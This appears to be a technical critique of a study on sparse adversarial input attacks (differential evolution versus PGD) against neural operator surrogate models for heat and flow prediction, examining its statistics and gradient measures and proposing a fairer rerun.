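The description of PGD alongside the results gives the number and size of the steps but not the update rule. If PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, the search fails the reach check, because 100 steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 1.0 and the allowed range is 2.0 wide.

If PGD multiplies the step size by the raw gradient, it probably moves even less. Suppose it climbs the relative output change, and the gradient has length gᵢ at step i. The distance travelled is at most 0.01·Σgᵢ, and for small unobstructed steps the output change grows by about 0.01·Σgᵢ². With 100 steps, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

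distance² ≤ growth in the output change

The largest change DE found on any model was 62.8%. If no larger change exists, such a search moves at most √0.628, or about 0.79.

The same description also leaves out how PGD picks its k inputs, which is just as important. Suppose PGD starts near the original input, takes a sign step and keeps the k largest changes. After the first step, all 102 changes are about equally large, so the choice is close to arbitrary. This would hurt PGD most on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, which respond to only a few inputs. But it can't be the whole explanation. At k = 1, all of DE's successes on NOMAD changed the velocity or the temperature. An arbitrary choice would pick one of those two only 2% of the time, yet PGD's success rate there was 16%.

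### Results that point to a failed search

PGD fails the test of enlarging the feasible set on two models, because its success rate fell when k rose from 1 to 3. The rate dropped from 6% to 0% on POD-DeepONet and from 8% to 6% on S-DeepONet. All the success rates in the comparison are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 inputs per setting, so the drops would be three inputs on POD-DeepONet and one on S-DeepONet. These counts are small, but the mean change on POD-DeepONet also fell, from 3.3% to 1.8%.

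PGD's mean change on POD-DeepONet is also below the random baseline at every k, but the comparison depends on how the team averaged each figure. PGD's figure covers all inputs, including failures. The random figure could be an average over all 50 draws or over the best draw for each input. The 100 heat-flux values have almost no effect on POD-DeepONet's output, so at k = 1 only 2 draws in 102 change a value that matters. Even if each of those changed the output by 37%, the most that DE found on this model, the average over all draws would be 0.7%. The reported 4.9% must therefore be an average over the best draw for each input.

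That makes the comparison less unfavorable to PGD than it first looks, but PGD still does worse. Fifty unguided forward passes found larger changes than 100 gradient steps did, and at k = 10 the changes were three times as large. The random baseline used all 310 test inputs rather than 50, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

At k = 1 on NOMAD, PGD succeeded on eight inputs and DE on six, so DE missed at least two if both searched the same feasible set. Oddly, five DE runs with different seeds gave identical success rates here. Either DE misses the same inputs every time, or PGD searched a different feasible set.

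Even the trend in DE's success rate as k increases is uncertain. In the main experiment, its success rate on POD-DeepONet rose from 24.5% at k = 1 to 29.6% at k = 10, reportedly on 310 inputs each time. With 310 inputs, the team's method would give a 95% interval of 24.8% to 34.9% for the k = 10 rate. The published interval is 21.8% to 38.8%, which fits about 108 inputs, so part of the rise could come from a different selection of inputs.

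### Were the gradients poor?

The study contains a direct measurement of the gradients. For each input i, the team computed the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to that input and took the length of this list, sᵢ, as the model's sensitivity to the input. From these they defined the effective perturbation dimension, which estimates how many inputs matter:

d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

For three inputs with sensitivities 4, 1 and 1, d_eff is 36/18 = 2. With 102 inputs, it would be 1 if only one input mattered and 102 if all mattered equally. The team also proved that changing only the most sensitive input achieves at least 1/√d_eff of the effect of changing every input. The proof assumes that the model is nearly linear over the allowed changes and that different inputs push the output in perpendicular directions. For a d_eff of 4.35, changing that one input would achieve at least 48%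 of the full effect.

The table compares the models. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third, and the last column gives the correlation between the sensitivities and how often DE chose each input.

| Model | d_eff | Mean of sᵢ | √(Σ sᵢ²), calculated | Correlation with DE's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | −0.47 (heat flux only) |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 0.99 |
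| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 0.57 |
| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 0.50 |

On S-DeepONet, the correlation of 0.99 is hard to reconcile with uninformative gradients. DE used thousands of queries to find inputs that the model's derivatives already identified. A gradient search could have picked the k inputs with the largest sensitivities and then searched over only their k values. Choosing the inputs is the hard part of a sparse search, and here the gradients were nearly enough to make that choice. The correlation doesn't prove that the derivatives would also have led to the best values, since the slope of a loss can change across an input's range.

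The correlation of −0.47 for POD-DeepONet means very little because it compares DE's choices with the model's heat-flux sensitivities, which are around 10⁻¹², or practically zero. Roy and colleagues still cite both correlations to support their hypothesis that each architecture needs its own training data.

POD-DeepONet's gradients point clearly to the velocity and the temperature, and all of DE's successes at k = 1 on this model changed one of those two inputs. The fixed patterns can't flatten the gradient in the way the team suggests, because the output is a weighted sum of patterns that don't depend on the 102 inputs. The patterns do limit which outputs the model can produce, which may well explain why its largest error stays below 40%.

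The team also describes POD-DeepONet's sensitivity as an order of magnitude smaller than that of the other models. This relies on the mean of sᵢ, which spreads the sensitivity of one or two inputs over all 102. The definition of d_eff gives

√(Σ sᵢ²) = 102 × (mean of sᵢ) / √d_eff

and by this measure the four models differ by less than a factor of 1.5. Elsewhere the study lists the means themselves as the values of √(Σ sᵢ²), and both can't be right. The main experiment favours the calculated values: at k = 1, DE succeeded more often on POD-DeepONet (24.5%) than on S-DeepONet (17.1%), MIMONet (9.4%) or NOMAD (8.6%).

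The team mentions one gradient problem that may have been real, which is that gradients can vanish when dropout is active during the attack. Dropout randomly switches off part of a network, here 10% of the hidden units, and normally runs only in training. If it was on while PGD ran, turning it off would fix the problem.

### What a 30% change measures

Measuring the change from the clean prediction makes sense for the threat the team considers, a faulty sensor or falsified data, because neither changes the real flow. The clean prediction is on average within about 1.5% of that flow, so a 30% change in the prediction means an error of roughly 28% or more.

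The measure is misleading if the plant itself changes, for example if the inlet velocity really rises from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second and brings in 19% more fluid. This matters most at k = 1, where every successful attack on three of the models, and 79% of those on S-DeepONet, changed the velocity or the temperature.

The team also argues that the changed inputs are hard to detect because they lie within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. For velocity and temperature this is reasonable. But the stated heat-flux profile is a multiple of one sine curve, and any average of such profiles is again a multiple of that curve. Replacing a single value breaks the shape, so the changed profile lies outside the hull, and comparing each reading with its neighbours could expose it. At the two ends of the wall the formula gives zero flux in every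 simulation, while the smallest permitted replacement is 6,285 watts per square metre. S-DeepONet is most vulnerable at one of those ends, so DE may be finding inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. (The reported mean flux is higher than the formula implies, so the real profiles may differ somewhat.)

Roy and colleagues switched to solver-based error in their follow-up, which used the Burgers equation with 64 grid points. DE searched for the centre and height of a bump added to the input, and a solver computed the correct answer for the changed input. They tested only DE and left PGD for future work. A standard model's error rose from 3.27% on clean inputs to 12.15% under the search. The best defended model's error was 1.21% on clean inputs and 0.83% under the search.

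A tester should be suspicious when error falls under attack. The bump's height can be zero, so the worst-case error for any input is at least its clean error. Unless the two averages cover different inputs, the search found bumps that were less harmful than no change for at least some inputs, and 0.83% overstates the model's robustness. The search has only two variables, so trying every combination of 64 centres and 21 heights would take 1,344 solver runs and come close to finding the true worst case.

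### What survives

DE's results against S-DeepONet hold whether or not the comparison with PGD was fair. With three of 102 values falsified, DE changed the model's output by more than 30% on 94.5% of the test inputs. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the model with sensors that can fail or be tampered with. At k = 1, checking the outputs for unusual values wouldn't have helped, because every successful change passed the team's outlier test.

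PGD beat DE on NOMAD at three of the four values of k, with a small fraction of the queries. Its largest lead was 41 inputs to 33, at k = 10. The statistical significance of that lead depends on how many inputs both methods broke, which the team doesn't report. If PGD broke all 33 that DE broke and eight more, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.008. If PGD alone broke 12 and DE alone broke four, the p-value is about 0.08.

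Many industrial models can only be queried, and testing them still requires DE or another method that uses only outputs. It is less clear how much evolution contributes, because the random baseline had 50 draws and DE had thousands. Of 6,000 random draws at k = 1, about 118 would change the velocity or the temperature, which might be enough to match DE on POD-DeepONet.

### A rerun that would settle it

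The models are small and fast, so a decisive comparison is affordable:

1. Use all 310 test inputs, the same allowed values for every search, and no dropout. Measure the error against the stored simulation of the original input, which is the correct answer when a sensor is wrong and requires no new solver run. Save the result for every input.
2. At k = 1, try every input at 21 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. This takes 102 × 21 = 2,142 forward passes, about a third of DE's allowance and roughly four seconds. Refining the best few values then gives a nearly exact answer, against which both DE and PGD can be scored.
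3. At k = 3, take the ten inputs that did best alone and try all 120 sets of three with each value at −1 or 1, which is 960 passes. This isn't exact, but it is a strong baseline. For POD-DeepONet, a grid of 21 by 21 velocities and temperatures should be enough at any larger k.
4. Let PGD choose its inputs by derivative times available change, or with the learned mask of Sparse-PGD. Start it away from the original input if it climbs the change from the clean prediction, and begin with steps large enough to cross the range. Sun found that replacing the whole change with a new full-budget one at every step quickly gave strong results on the Burgers equation, while gradual steps did much better on Navier–Stokes, so both are worth trying. At each larger k, add the best result from the smaller one as a starting point.
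5. Give PGD, DE and random search the same number of queries. DE's allowance of 6,000k corresponds to 30k PGD runs of 100 steps. Repeat the comparison at equal running time, and give the L-BFGS-B refinement to every method or to none.
6. Run the flow solver on a sample of final inputs to see which changes would also be errors if the plant had really changed. At 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, 50 inputs take 38 to 75 hours.
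7. Compare the methods input by input with the McNemar test, over several seeds.

If the repaired PGD comes close to the enumeration on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, its published failures came from how the team ran it. If it still misses inputs that enumeration and DE both find, the next step is to compare its derivatives with finite differences at the points where it stopped, which takes 103 forward passes per point. A mismatch would support the team's explanation, while a match would mean that PGD had selected the wrong inputs or stopped at a local optimum.
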